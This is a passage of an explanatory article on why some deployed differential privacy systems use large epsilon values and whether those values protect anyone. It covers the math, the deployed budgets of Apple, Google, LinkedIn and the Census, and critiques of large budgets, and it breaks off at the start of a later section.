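# Large Epsilon Values in Differential Privacy: Why They Were Chosen and Whether They Protect Anyone

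## What epsilon measures and what counts as large

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for the results of calculations on personal data, such as a table of counts, a survey estimate or a trained machine-learning model. It limits how much any one person's data can change the result. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Statistical agencies and technology companies have since used it in censuses, phones and browsers.

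Researchers usually consider an epsilon of about 1 or less strong. Many working systems run at 4, 16 or more, and people in the field disagree about whether such systems protect anybody. Much of the difficulty arises because the privacy bound grows exponentially with epsilon. One person's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 2.7 when epsilon is 1, and by up to 8.9 million when it is 16.

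Differential privacy grew out of a more ambitious goal. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork uses a parable to explain why no useful database can meet that goal. An attacker who already knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Turing's height from a database of average heights, even if Turing never supplied any data to it. Differential privacy therefore limits only the extra risk that a person takes on by joining the database.

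### The definition

Let M be an algorithm that makes some random choices, for example by adding random noise to a count. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ (delta) is zero, no output, and no consequence of an output, can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. D and D′ can be swapped in the formula, so no output can be less than 1/e^ε times as likely either. The probabilities come only from M's random choices and don't depend on what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other row of the dataset.

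The standard way to meet the definition for a simple count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution (a sharp symmetric peak with exponential tails) with a standard deviation of √2/ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has to blur a difference of that size. The standard deviation is about 14 at epsilon 0.1, 1.4 at epsilon 1, and 0.2 at epsilon 7. At epsilon 7, rounding the noisy count to the nearest whole number gives the exact count 97% of the time.

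"Differ in one person's data" can mean two things. Under add-or-remove, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, the datasets are the same size but one record has different contents, which makes sense for a census, where everyone knows that you took part and only your answers are secret. The 2006 paper used replace-one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with an add-or-remove epsilon of 7 may have a replace-one epsilon as high as 14. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) point out this factor of two in the journal version of their paper. Comparing two published epsilons without checking the convention can therefore be badly misleading.

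The privacy unit, which is whatever neighbouring datasets differ by, matters even more. It can be a person, a person's data for one day, or a single record. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) considers a film recommendation service. If the unit is one viewing, the guarantee hides whether a customer watched a given film, but not a taste for pornography that runs through the customer's whole history. A guarantee for the whole history hides that too. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, by the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, describes a fictional model trained on hospital visits, with an epsilon of 21 per patient, 7 per visit and 2 per diagnosis. All three numbers correctly describe the same program, so a press release could truthfully quote any of them.

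Delta is a small allowance by which the bound may fail. In *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, Canonne (2021) illustrates the worst case with an algorithm that picks a fraction δ of the records at random and publishes them in full. This algorithm satisfies the definition with epsilon equal to zero, but with a million records and a delta of one in a thousand, it would expose a thousand people. This is why a common rule of thumb is to keep delta far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Canonne adds that the algorithms people actually use don't fail in this way. With Gaussian noise, for instance, the privacy loss sometimes exceeds epsilon, but it is much less likely to exceed it by a large amount.

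### Where the noise goes in

In the central model, a trusted party, called the curator, holds everyone's true data and adds noise to the totals it publishes. In the local model, each person or device adds noise before sending any data, so no trusted party is needed.

Survey researchers introduced randomised response, the oldest local method, in 1965 to ask people about sensitive matters, four decades before differential privacy was defined. In the form that computer scientists use, the respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers the yes-or-no question truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips a second coin and answers "yes" or "no" according to the result. Somebody whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and somebody whose true answer is "no" does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is ln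 3, or about 1.1.

An interviewer who thought there was a 10% chance that a respondent had evaded tax should raise that to 25% after hearing "yes". That is a real change, but the respondent can still plausibly say that the coin produced the answer. The course chapter *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* (2021) explains that the same survey can be run at another epsilon by changing the coins so that the true answer comes out with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At epsilon 3, that probability is 95%. At epsilon 7, respondents would give a false answer about once in 1,100 times, which hardly anybody would call deniability.

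The local model is less accurate than the central model at the same epsilon. If a million people answer the two-coin survey, the estimate of how many have the sensitive trait will typically be off by about 870. A trusted curator who holds the true answers can publish the count at the same epsilon of ln 3 with an error of about 1.3. The gap widens as more people take part, because the local error grows with the square root of the number of people and the central error stays the same.

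### Repeated use, groups and model training

Every release from the same data uses up some privacy. If an attacker asks q questions and each answer has privacy loss at most ε, the total loss is at most qε, however the attacker chooses the questions. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) states this basic rule of composition. The rule is why people call epsilon a privacy budget. A budget of 2 allows two calculations at epsilon 1, or one at epsilon 1 and two at one half.

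Composition reflects a real loss of privacy, because somebody who can ask the same question repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, can average the noise away. Dwork gives a smaller example with the coin-flip survey. In it, each person holds two sensitive bits and randomises each one separately, with an epsilon of ln 3 per bit. A person whose bits are both 1 reports two 1s with probability 9/16, and a person whose bits are both 0 does so with probability 1/16. The ratio is 9, so the joint epsilon is ln 9, about 2.2, which is exactly the sum of the two separate epsilons.

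Adding up the epsilons of a long sequence of noisy steps overstates the total. Privacy accounting gives tighter totals, but it generally requires a delta above zero. A total epsilon of 20 may therefore come from one very revealing release or from a great many that each reveal little, and you can't tell which from the total alone.

The same arithmetic applies to groups, so if k records change at once, the bound becomes kε. This applies to a family of k people concerned about what their data jointly reveal, and to one person who contributed k records to a system whose privacy unit is the record. In Ted's hospital example, a patient with two visits has an epsilon of 14. Delta also grows, and it grows fast when epsilon is large. For two records, applying the inequality twice turns δ into (1 + e^ε)δ, which at epsilon 7 is about 1,100 times the original δ.

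Training a neural network involves composition over thousands of steps. At each step, ordinary training takes a small random batch of the data, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters), and updates the model. The standard private version, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each training example and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, which limits how much one example can change the model in that step. It then adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to the same length, to the sum of the gradients before updating the model. An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and reports one epsilon for a chosen delta. By default, the unit of privacy is one training example, which may be much less than everything a person wrote.

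The noise greatly reduces accuracy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) reports that the best ordinary models reach around 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while one trained entirely with differential privacy at epsilon 8 reaches 39.2%.

### What a given epsilon allows an attacker

The factor e^ε is hard to picture on its own. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) interprets the guarantee both in terms of an attacker's beliefs and in terms of an attacker's error rates.

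An attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is in a dataset of diabetes patients, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies these odds by the ratio between the probability of that output if Alice is in the data and its probability if she isn't. When delta is zero, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. At epsilon 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23%. At epsilon 3, they can rise to 20.1 to 9, or 69%. At epsilon 7, they can rise to 1,097 to 9, or more than 99%.

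The cap applies only to what the attacker learns from Alice's own record. If a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, an attacker who knows that Alice smokes will infer that she has a higher risk of it, whether or not she took part in the study. That inference isn't a privacy loss under the definition of differential privacy.

*How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011) constructs a case in which an attacker gets near the cap. Four students have 1, 2, 3 and 10 days of absence. A school leaves out the one who was on academic probation and answers a query for the average absence of the other three, with Laplace noise added. The attacker knows all four attendance records but not which student is missing, and so starts with a 25% belief in each. In one worked instance at epsilon 5, a single noisy average raised the attacker's belief in the right student to 97%. At epsilon 0.5 it rose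 to 35%, and at 0.01 it stayed at about 25%. The case is not typical, since there are only four students, the one left out is an extreme outlier, and the attacker already knows nearly everything. But differential privacy has to hold even in such cases, and at epsilon 5 it permits this increase in the attacker's belief.

Error rates give the other reading. In a membership inference attack, somebody looks at an output and guesses whether a given record was in the data. Let S be the set of outputs that make the attacker say "yes, it was". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], with the record present, is the attack's true positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags), and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], with the record absent, is its false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). The definition becomes

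true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

An attacker who accepts false alarms on 1% of non-members can catch at most 2.7% of members at epsilon 1 and at most 20% at epsilon 3 (ignoring delta). At epsilon 7 the same calculation gives 1,097%, so it sets no limit. It sets one only for attackers who accept fewer false alarms. If an attacker accepts them on 1 in 10,000 non-members, they can catch at most 11% of members at epsilon 7.

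The table puts the readings side by side, with delta at zero.

| Epsilon | Factor e^ε | Highest belief from a 10% prior | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Chance of a true answer in a coin-flip survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% | 73% |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 3 | 25% | 3% | 75% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | no limit from the formula | 99.3% |
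| 7 | 1,097 | 99.2% | no limit from the formula | 99.9% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.9999% | no limit from the formula | 99.99999% |

### Where "about 1" comes from

An epsilon of 1 has no special mathematical significance. The 2006 paper called epsilon a parameter "chosen by policy" and explained it using the approximation that e^ε is roughly 1 + ε for small values, so an epsilon of 0.1 means any probability can change by up to about 10%. The approximation is poor at 1, where the true factor is 2.7 rather than 2, and useless at 5.

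Dwork's 2008 survey, *Differential Privacy*, describes the choice of epsilon as "essentially a social question" and notes that researchers tend to think of values such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3. Dwork and Smith repeat the list a year later, and *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* also repeats it. The largest value, ln 3, is also the epsilon of the two-coin survey.

The 2008 survey also gives a reason, which people tend to omit when they cite the convention. If the probability of a bad event is very small, doubling or tripling it may be tolerable. If the probability is already close to unacceptable, an increase by a factor of 1.01 might be tolerable, but even a factor of e^0.1, about 10% more, would not be. By this argument, the right epsilon depends on how likely the harm was to begin with, and even ln 3 is suitable only when the harm was very unlikely.

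The same reasoning applies to larger values. At epsilon 7, an event with a baseline probability of one in a million could become as likely as one in 900. Some people might accept that risk if the event were only mildly embarrassing. But at epsilon 7 the bound gives no protection against an event with a baseline of one in a thousand, and at epsilon 16 it gives none against the one-in-a-million event either. The early texts therefore support treating values well above 1 as weak guarantees, but this is a judgement about tolerable risk, and someone considering a different risk could reasonably judge differently. In 2025, Cyffers described 1 as the usual boundary for a "small" epsilon while arguing that the field attaches too much importance to particular values.

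### A ceiling on the loss

The values in the table are maximums, because epsilon is an upper bound on privacy loss. A small epsilon proves that no attack can do much, but a large one proves very little about whether a system is safe or unsafe. At epsilon 16, the definition permits an output that almost identifies Alice, but we can't tell from epsilon whether a particular system ever produces one.

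How far the actual privacy loss falls below epsilon depends on the algorithm. In the coin-flip survey, the two are equal because the ratio between the two probabilities is exactly e^ε, and a survey at epsilon 7 collects nearly everyone's true answer. Ted makes the same point about releasing a single histogram, where researchers know the best possible way to measure the loss.

With a long chain of steps, as in model training, the reported epsilon may be well above the true one, because the accounting gives only an upper bound. Ted's fictional hospital team lowers its epsilon from 42 to 21 with better mathematics, without changing the program. Dwork, in a later article also called *Differential privacy*, observes that loose bounds make deployments conservative by definition, and that under heavy composition they lose much potential accuracy. The bound must also cover an attacker with unlimited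 computing power who knows everything except the target's record, and it must cover the most exposed person in the data. A real attacker may know far less, and most people may be much less exposed. None of this slack is guaranteed, so a team that relies on it needs other evidence that it exists.

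## The values used in deployed systems and the reasons given for them

Two sources collect the epsilon values of working systems. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a web page that Ted keeps updated, covers organisations that have published their parameters. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) compares 42 commercial and government deployments with 81 academic papers. Khavkin and Toch calculated epsilon per day for recurring collections where they could, and found a median of 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for government bodies and non-profits, and 0.1 in the academic papers. The typical company value isn't enormous, at least per day, but the values vary very widely.

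The table gives a selection of deployed values, mostly using Ted's figures. "User-day" means everything one user contributes in a day. The last three rows show small values for contrast.

| System | Epsilon | Delta | Privacy unit | Where the noise goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, newly typed words | 8 or 16 (sources differ) | 0 | User-day | On the device |
| Apple, popular emoji | 4 | 0 | User-day | On the device |
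| Apple, types of health data in use | 2 | 0 | User-day | On the device |
| Google Gboard, next-word models | 0.69 to 10.61 | 10⁻⁵ | Device (sources differ on the period) | Centrally |
| Google Gboard, discovery of new words | 10 locally, 0.32 centrally | 0 locally, 10⁻¹⁰ centrally | One word | On the device |
| Google VaultGemma | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | Centrally |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | User, per month and per analyst | Centrally |
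| LinkedIn, labour market reports | 28.8 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | One hiring event | Centrally |
| LinkedIn, post analytics | "in the hundreds" | Not given | Not given | Centrally |
| Microsoft, suggested replies | 4 | 10⁻⁷ | A user's data over six months | Centrally |
| Microsoft, human trafficking data | 12 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Victim | Centrally |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | 0 | Birth of a single baby | Centrally |
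| US Census Bureau, map of homes and workplaces | 8.6 | 10⁻⁵ | Person | Centrally |
| Google Shopping, page views | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | User-day | Centrally |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵ | User-day | Centrally |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | 0 | User | Centrally |

The figure for LinkedIn's post analytics is the least reliable, because it comes from Ted, and Khavkin and Toch found no published value. A later section covers the 2020 US census, which had an epsilon of 19.61.

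Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained and deployed more than twenty models that predict the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports their guarantees as values of ρ (rho) between 0.2 and 2, so the range shown here is in a different form from the one Google published. ρ is the single parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise.

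Converting ρ to epsilon requires choosing a delta. A common formula is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ρ = 1.86, the highest Gboard value on Ted's list, it gives an epsilon of 11.1 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and 14.9 at 10⁻¹⁰. Ted uses the larger delta and a slightly tighter formula, so the top of the range is 10.61. Khavkin and Toch use the smaller delta. Google's more recent models have ρ between 0.014 and 0.15, and Khavkin and Toch give an epsilon of 0.99 for the Brazilian Portuguese model at the smaller delta. In this case at least, the epsilon of a deployed product has fallen over time.

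*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's epsilon of 2 is low compared with others in this table, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) rather than to each person. For someone whose writing fills 50 such sequences in the training data, the group arithmetic in the previous section gives an epsilon bound of 100.

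### How organisations choose

In 2016, Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at all seven organisations they knew of that used differential privacy. Three were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. Their privacy budgets differed by more than a factor of ten. One interviewee was considering an epsilon of 1, 2 or 4 over a year, while another had an overall budget of 0.1.

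The methods for choosing epsilon varied as much as the values. Some teams ran simulations and chose an epsilon that made the results accurate enough for the product. One team said it "anchored" on an earlier deployment and worked out which epsilon would give the same accuracy. The person whose budget was 0.1 called it "an arbitrary choice", so small values aren't always better justified than large ones.

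Only one team put privacy first. It estimated the probability that someone could identify a person from repeated reports, and set epsilon to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. It then found that the results were more accurate than it needed, so it collected data from fewer people. Almost all the other teams favoured useful results over privacy when the two conflicted.

Interviewees also had trouble explaining to colleagues why a total budget mattered, or why nobody could ask more questions once it had run out. Theorems persuaded few people, and simulations with sliders worked better. The simulations helped to get differential privacy adopted, but they showed people only that the results would still be useful.

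The reasons that organisations have published since then look similar. Of the 32 commercial deployments that Khavkin and Toch examined, eight had no stated reason for their choice of epsilon. Nine organisations cited a balance of privacy and usefulness, five a fixed target (usually for accuracy), six common practice and four a policy or regulation. Academics justified their choices less often. Of the 81 papers, 48 gave no justification and another 13 gave an arbitrary one.

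Common practice can become circular when organisations base their choice of ε on earlier releases. Israel's Ministry of Health looked at other organisations' releases, decided to stay below 10, and published its birth data at 9.98. Microsoft instead sets a fixed maximum of 4 for any user's data over six months when it trains machine-learning models. Its researchers tested their method for suggested replies at values from 0.5 to 4 and used 3 as the typical setting, but the company deployed it at the maximum. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33% weaker guarantee. The allowed ratio, e^ε, is 2.7 times as large at 4 as at 3.

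The Google Trends experiments used an epsilon of 6 per user. The live service uses 2, but this applies to each search query separately, so a user who makes many queries accumulates a higher total epsilon.

### Accuracy and repeated collection

Accuracy is the most common reason for a large epsilon, and it matters most for small datasets, because the same amount of noise is a much larger share of a count of 50 than of a count of 50,000. Recurve, an energy analytics company, released statistics based on 4,948 household electricity meters. It chose epsilon to keep the error around 1%, which led to a value of 6.8 before a correction for sampling.

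Choosing epsilon to meet an accuracy target doesn't always lead to a large value. Google took what it called a "utility-first approach" to its city travel statistics, where it needed an average error of about 3%. It has far more data than Recurve and could meet the target at an epsilon of 2 per user per week.

Epsilon adds up across queries, so a system with a small epsilon per query can have a large total. LinkedIn lets marketers query statistics about the members who engage with their content, and each answer has an epsilon of only 0.15. An analyst can send many queries, so LinkedIn limits each analyst to a monthly total of 34.9. It also fixes the noise for each day, so an analyst can't average the noise away by repeating a query that day. The cap resets every month. By simple addition, an analyst who used all of it for a year could reach a total of 419 for one member, and two analysts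 who shared their answers could reach twice that.

LinkedIn's labour market reports are a simpler example of how the total epsilon depends on how much of a program's output is counted. LinkedIn's paper gives an epsilon of 4.8 for a report on who is hiring. Each report covers three months and LinkedIn publishes one every month, so a person's change of job appears in three reports, and Ted's list triples the figure to 14.4. A second report, on which jobs are available, uses the same events at the same epsilon, which brings the list's total to 28.8.

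### Noise on the device, and Gboard's two numbers

Engineers often raise epsilon in the local model to make up for its lower accuracy. Khavkin and Toch compared 12 local deployments with 38 central ones and found significantly higher epsilon values in the local group.

However, the large local epsilon may not reflect what the analyst can learn. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) describes how Google finds words that many people type but that Gboard's dictionary lacks. Each phone randomises its reports with an epsilon of 10 per word. A yes-or-no answer randomised with that epsilon would be false about once in 22,000 times, so anybody who could read a single report would learn almost exactly what the user had typed.

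Suppose a million phones answer such a question, and the analyst sees only the total. About 45 of the answers will be false, and this number will typically vary by about 7 from one run to the next. One phone can change the total by at most 1, which is hard to detect when the number of false answers varies by about 7. The real system is more complicated but works on the same principle. For somebody who sees only the noisy totals, its epsilon is 0.32, with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

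Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different attackers. The central figure holds only if the system combines the reports without anyone seeing them individually. Otherwise, the user is left with the local guarantee of 10. Each guarantee covers a single word. A user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, and the local bound for all 60 is 600.

### Loose accounting, trial attacks and the case for any finite bound

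Some epsilon values are large partly because of the mathematics available when they were calculated. Researchers later found better composition theorems for a component of LinkedIn's audience system, which lower its epsilon without any change to what LinkedIn does. Several values on Ted's list also fell when Ted adopted a tighter formula for converting ρ to epsilon.

One way to justify a large value is to test whether attacks on the system succeed. Ted reports that LinkedIn used a practical attack to set the privacy parameters for its post analytics, which give authors engagement figures such as views and shares. The company wants to stop authors from identifying individual viewers. If the statistics broke viewers down by employer, for example, and the count for a small firm went from zero to one just after a particular person opened the page, the author could guess who it was. Noise would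 make that guess less reliable. The US Census Bureau also relied partly on attacks, and Google's engineers have tested keyboard models with planted secrets.

This approach appeals to engineers because it addresses the threat the product actually faces. However, the failure of one attack is little evidence that a better one would also fail. When LinkedIn's chosen epsilon is in the hundreds, the formal bound rules out practically nothing, so nearly all the assurance depends on how strong the tested attack was. The team in Dwork's interviews that worked back from the risk of identification also started from a realistic threat, but it used that threat to limit epsilon before considering accuracy.

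Some defend large epsilons on the grounds that any finite bound is better than none. Ted argues that when an organisation rejects differential privacy because the epsilon would be too high, it usually publishes the data anyway, using an older method such as k-anonymity. That method makes each person look the same as at least k − 1 others on certain attributes, but it does not bound privacy loss. John Abowd, formerly the Census Bureau's chief scientist, similarly argues that an agency should first move from an infinite privacy loss to a bounded one, and then work on lowering it.

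The second step of this argument is the stronger one. If somebody breaks a differentially private system that has a large epsilon, its operators can lower epsilon until the guarantee becomes meaningful. The operators of a k-anonymous system may have to redesign it, because raising k from 20 to 30 won't stop an attack that compares overlapping tables. The fact that epsilon is finite is a much weaker argument on its own. At an epsilon of 34.9, the definition allows one person's data to make an outcome about 1.4 million billion times as likely, which is too weak a limit for anyone to rely on. The comparison also assumes that the only alternative is a worse method, but an organisation might publish fewer statistics or publish them less often. Dwork and colleagues warn that large values can amount to "privacy theatre", in which a company gets the technique's reputation but provides little of its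 protection.

### Apple's daily budgets

Apple was the first big company to advertise differential privacy to the public. At its developer conference in June 2016, software chief Craig Federighi said the technique would let Apple learn from many users while keeping each person's information "completely private" (Hackett, 2016, *Here's How Apple Balances Data Analysis With Privacy*). A slide behind him showed praise from Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the standard textbook on the subject. Apple didn't publish an epsilon, even after academics and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on it to do so.

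Tang, Korolova and three colleagues worked out Apple's epsilon values from its software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They decompiled the code, read its configuration files, and changed settings to see what the computer would send. They found that the epsilon for each piece of data was modest, either 1 or 2, and that the code blocked anything with a higher value from being sent.

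The daily totals were much larger because the software could send several pieces of data a day. It allowed two new words at an epsilon of 2 each, one emoji and one search hint at 1 each, and ten links into apps at 1 each, for a total of 16. The link feature didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so the actual maximum there was 6. On iPhones the feature was active but the allowance for new words was smaller, so the maximum was 14.

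These allowances renewed every day, and any unused part carried over. Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who types no emoji for 20 days and builds up a balance of 20. She then types two emoji in each of ten languages. The software sends ten of them in the first report and ten the next day, for a privacy loss of 10 each time. The system did not limit the total privacy loss over the life of the device. An iPhone that used its full allowance every day would reach a total of 420 in 30 days.

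Apple could also change the allowances without telling anyone. Between two minor versions of macOS, it doubled the number of new words that a computer could send. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29, to 43.

Apple disputed many of these findings. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, the company objected that the researchers had added up the epsilons for different types of data, assuming that someone could combine them. Apple also said that it rejected IP addresses, limited how long it kept the data, and collected data only from people who had agreed.

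Apple then published its own account. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains that reports arrive without device identifiers and that a restricted server immediately discards IP addresses, after which nobody can tell whether an emoji report and a web report came from the same user. It also says that Apple's epsilons are in line with values proposed in the research literature. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists the values for each feature. For emoji, epsilon is 4 per report, with one report a day, while Tang and colleagues had found 1 in the earlier software. For new words, it is 4 per report with two reports a day, or 8 a day. Ted's list gives 16, possibly from another version of the document. Adding up the daily maximums for all the features in the overview, as the researchers did, gives 38.

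Whether to add up the epsilons of a user's reports depends on whom the guarantee is meant to protect against. If Apple removes the identifiers as it describes, an analyst inside the company can't tell which reports came from the same user, and the sum overstates what that analyst can learn. But Apple adds noise on the device so that users don't have to trust its server. Someone who intercepts the reports as they leave one phone can connect all of them, and so could Apple if it stopped discarding IP addresses. Against those attackers the sum is the right bound, and Apple's reply replaces part of the mathematical guarantee with a promise about how it runs its servers.

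In *Differential privacy, part 3*, the digital rights organisation Access Now considered Apple's protections strong in practice and thought that even a malicious employee would struggle to learn much about one user. It also noted that Apple did not refute, in its document, the central finding that the privacy loss measured by epsilon grows without limit. Researchers at Imperial College London later showed how someone who holds many of a user's reports could infer that user's preferences.

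More recently, Apple has used differential privacy to learn what people ask for in Genmoji, its custom emoji generator. Apple explains that it sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it. This explanation is easier to understand than an epsilon, but it describes what Apple can find in the totals and doesn't limit what one device's report reveals.

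### What a list of epsilons leaves out

Ted warns readers not to rank organisations by these numbers, giving the example of two systems, one with an epsilon of 0.2 per user-day and the other with 3 per user-month. The first protects any single day better, but its epsilon adds up to 6 over a 30-day month, so the second protects the month better. "User" can also mean a device, an account or a household, so somebody with a phone and a tablet may count as two users. The list also doesn't distinguish between systems that use the add-or-remove convention and those that use replace-one.

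Some published epsilon values don't cover the whole process. Facebook omitted regions with fewer than 300 users from its pandemic mobility maps, apparently without using differential privacy to identify them. Google used some extra privacy budget to adjust how it computed its own mobility reports, but didn't state how much.

Recurve's technical paper miscalculated the effect of sampling on its epsilon. It multiplied the original value of 6.8 by the share of meters sampled, 0.124, and reported 0.843. The correct formula, ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)), gives 4.72. Published figures also differ for Google Chrome's old system for collecting browsing statistics. Access Now read the code and found lifetime budgets of 4.39 or 7.78 for repeated reports of the same value, while Khavkin and Toch list 25.63 per user-day, assuming a report every half hour.

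Epsilon also doesn't show how the data would leak in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues imagine a survey of how many people floss their teeth. One analyst publishes every person's name and answer, and another publishes only the exact total. Neither adds noise, so both have an infinite epsilon, even though the first exposes everyone and the second almost no one. Two systems with an epsilon of 20 can differ similarly.

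Both collections depend on what organisations choose to disclose, and many that say they use differential privacy have published no parameters or no privacy unit. Dwork and colleagues proposed a public "Epsilon Registry", in which companies would disclose these details and their reasons. Even if the registry were complete, someone would have to check the entries against the software, as Tang and colleagues did, which is hard for outsiders when a company adds the noise on its own servers.

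## The argument that large values have no theoretical backing

Some of the sharpest criticism of large epsilons comes from a research group at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Catalonia. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020), Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia wrote that the guarantee "completely fades away" at values such as 14. They cited Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, who had called values that high pointless for privacy. The group works on the older methods that statistical offices use to disguise data, and it defends k-anonymity, so it has a stake in the comparison. Its argument has several steps, and Cyffers and Ted answer most of them.

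### An almost empty bound

At epsilon 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000. The definition then permits an attack that correctly classifies 99.995% of the people in a dataset and the same share of those outside it, and an attack on a coin-flip survey with this epsilon can reach that accuracy.

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, make the same point about epsilon 20. At that value, the formula constrains only outputs whose probability without the person's data is below e^−20, or about 1 in 485 million. They also construct an algorithm that satisfies the definition at a large epsilon but that nobody would intuitively call private. They add in a footnote that differential privacy still guarantees something. When delta is zero, for example, any output that can occur with Alice's data can also occur without it, so an attacker can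 never be completely certain that her data was included, but this gives her very little protection. The researchers who tested language models with planted secrets also accepted that their largest epsilons carried no meaningful theoretical guarantee.

The critics sometimes overstate how soon the bound becomes useless. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) measures an attack by its advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It cites a theorem that caps the advantage at e^ε − 1, and concludes that the theory gives no real protection above epsilon 1 because an advantage can't exceed 1. But applying the definition of differential privacy in both directions gives a tighter cap of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at epsilon 1, 0.76 at 2, 0.96 at 4 and 0.9999 at 10. The theory therefore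 still guarantees some protection at epsilon 2, but not much at 4 and practically none at 10.

One reply is that epsilon limits what the most revealing output can disclose, and that output may be very rare. Cyffers notes that when a randomised report names one emoji out of thousands, it is true only 75% of the time at an epsilon of about 9.3, the same rate as in the two-coin survey at an epsilon of ln 3. Another reply is that the published epsilon may be a poor summary of a better guarantee. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, found that the 2020 US census epsilon of 19.61, taken alone, puts almost no limit on attacks. But the guarantee from which the Census Bureau calculated it limits them about as well as an epsilon of 3 to 4, at the error rates statisticians usually consider.

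That result weakens the case against systems that use Gaussian noise and convert their guarantee to epsilon at the end, but not the case against a coin-flip survey, where epsilon is exact. It also fits badly with Cyffers's advice to convert everything to epsilon and delta for reporting and to focus mainly on the order of magnitude. Values of 5 and 10 have roughly the same order of magnitude, but the allowed ratio is 148 times as large at 10.

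### Ghosts and humans

Dwork, another of the inventors, has a different objection, about what people can infer from the value of epsilon. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world where ghosts and humans live, work and fall ill in exactly the same way. The only difference is that humans have records in statistical databases and ghosts don't. An attacker has fifty years to find out whether a particular fifty-year-old is a ghost or a human. The attacker may know everything else about the target, run clinical trials, expose the target to chemicals, and even create people to fill the databases.

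If the total epsilon is small, an attacker can't tell whether the target has any records at all, no matter what the databases contain or which algorithms ran on them. The attacker therefore can't have learned anything from the contents of those records. This is why small epsilons are comparable across very different systems, provided that they cover everything about a person.

When epsilon is large, an attacker may be able to tell whether a person's data was included, and we can infer nothing more about that person's privacy from the guarantee. Dwork and colleagues conclude that reasoning that works for small values "becomes unsound when ε is large".

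This argument is only about how to interpret epsilon. The inequality in the definition still holds at epsilon 20, and epsilons still add up across releases. But you can no longer judge how much protection the algorithm gives from epsilon alone, so you have to examine the algorithm itself.

Dwork and colleagues don't rule out large values either. They would consider weaker protection in the search for a cancer cure, or where contracts, ethics codes and laws also restrain the people who use the data. A large epsilon makes it possible that a system is the "privacy theatre" they warn of, but doesn't prove it. That is one reason they want companies to publish the rest of the design along with epsilon.

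### A proof that needs a test

Statistical offices traditionally protected data by trial and error. They removed or blurred details, measured how easily somebody could identify people in the result, and adjusted the method until the risk seemed low enough. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to propose privacy models, such as k-anonymity and later differential privacy, that were meant to make this measuring unnecessary by setting a privacy condition in advance.

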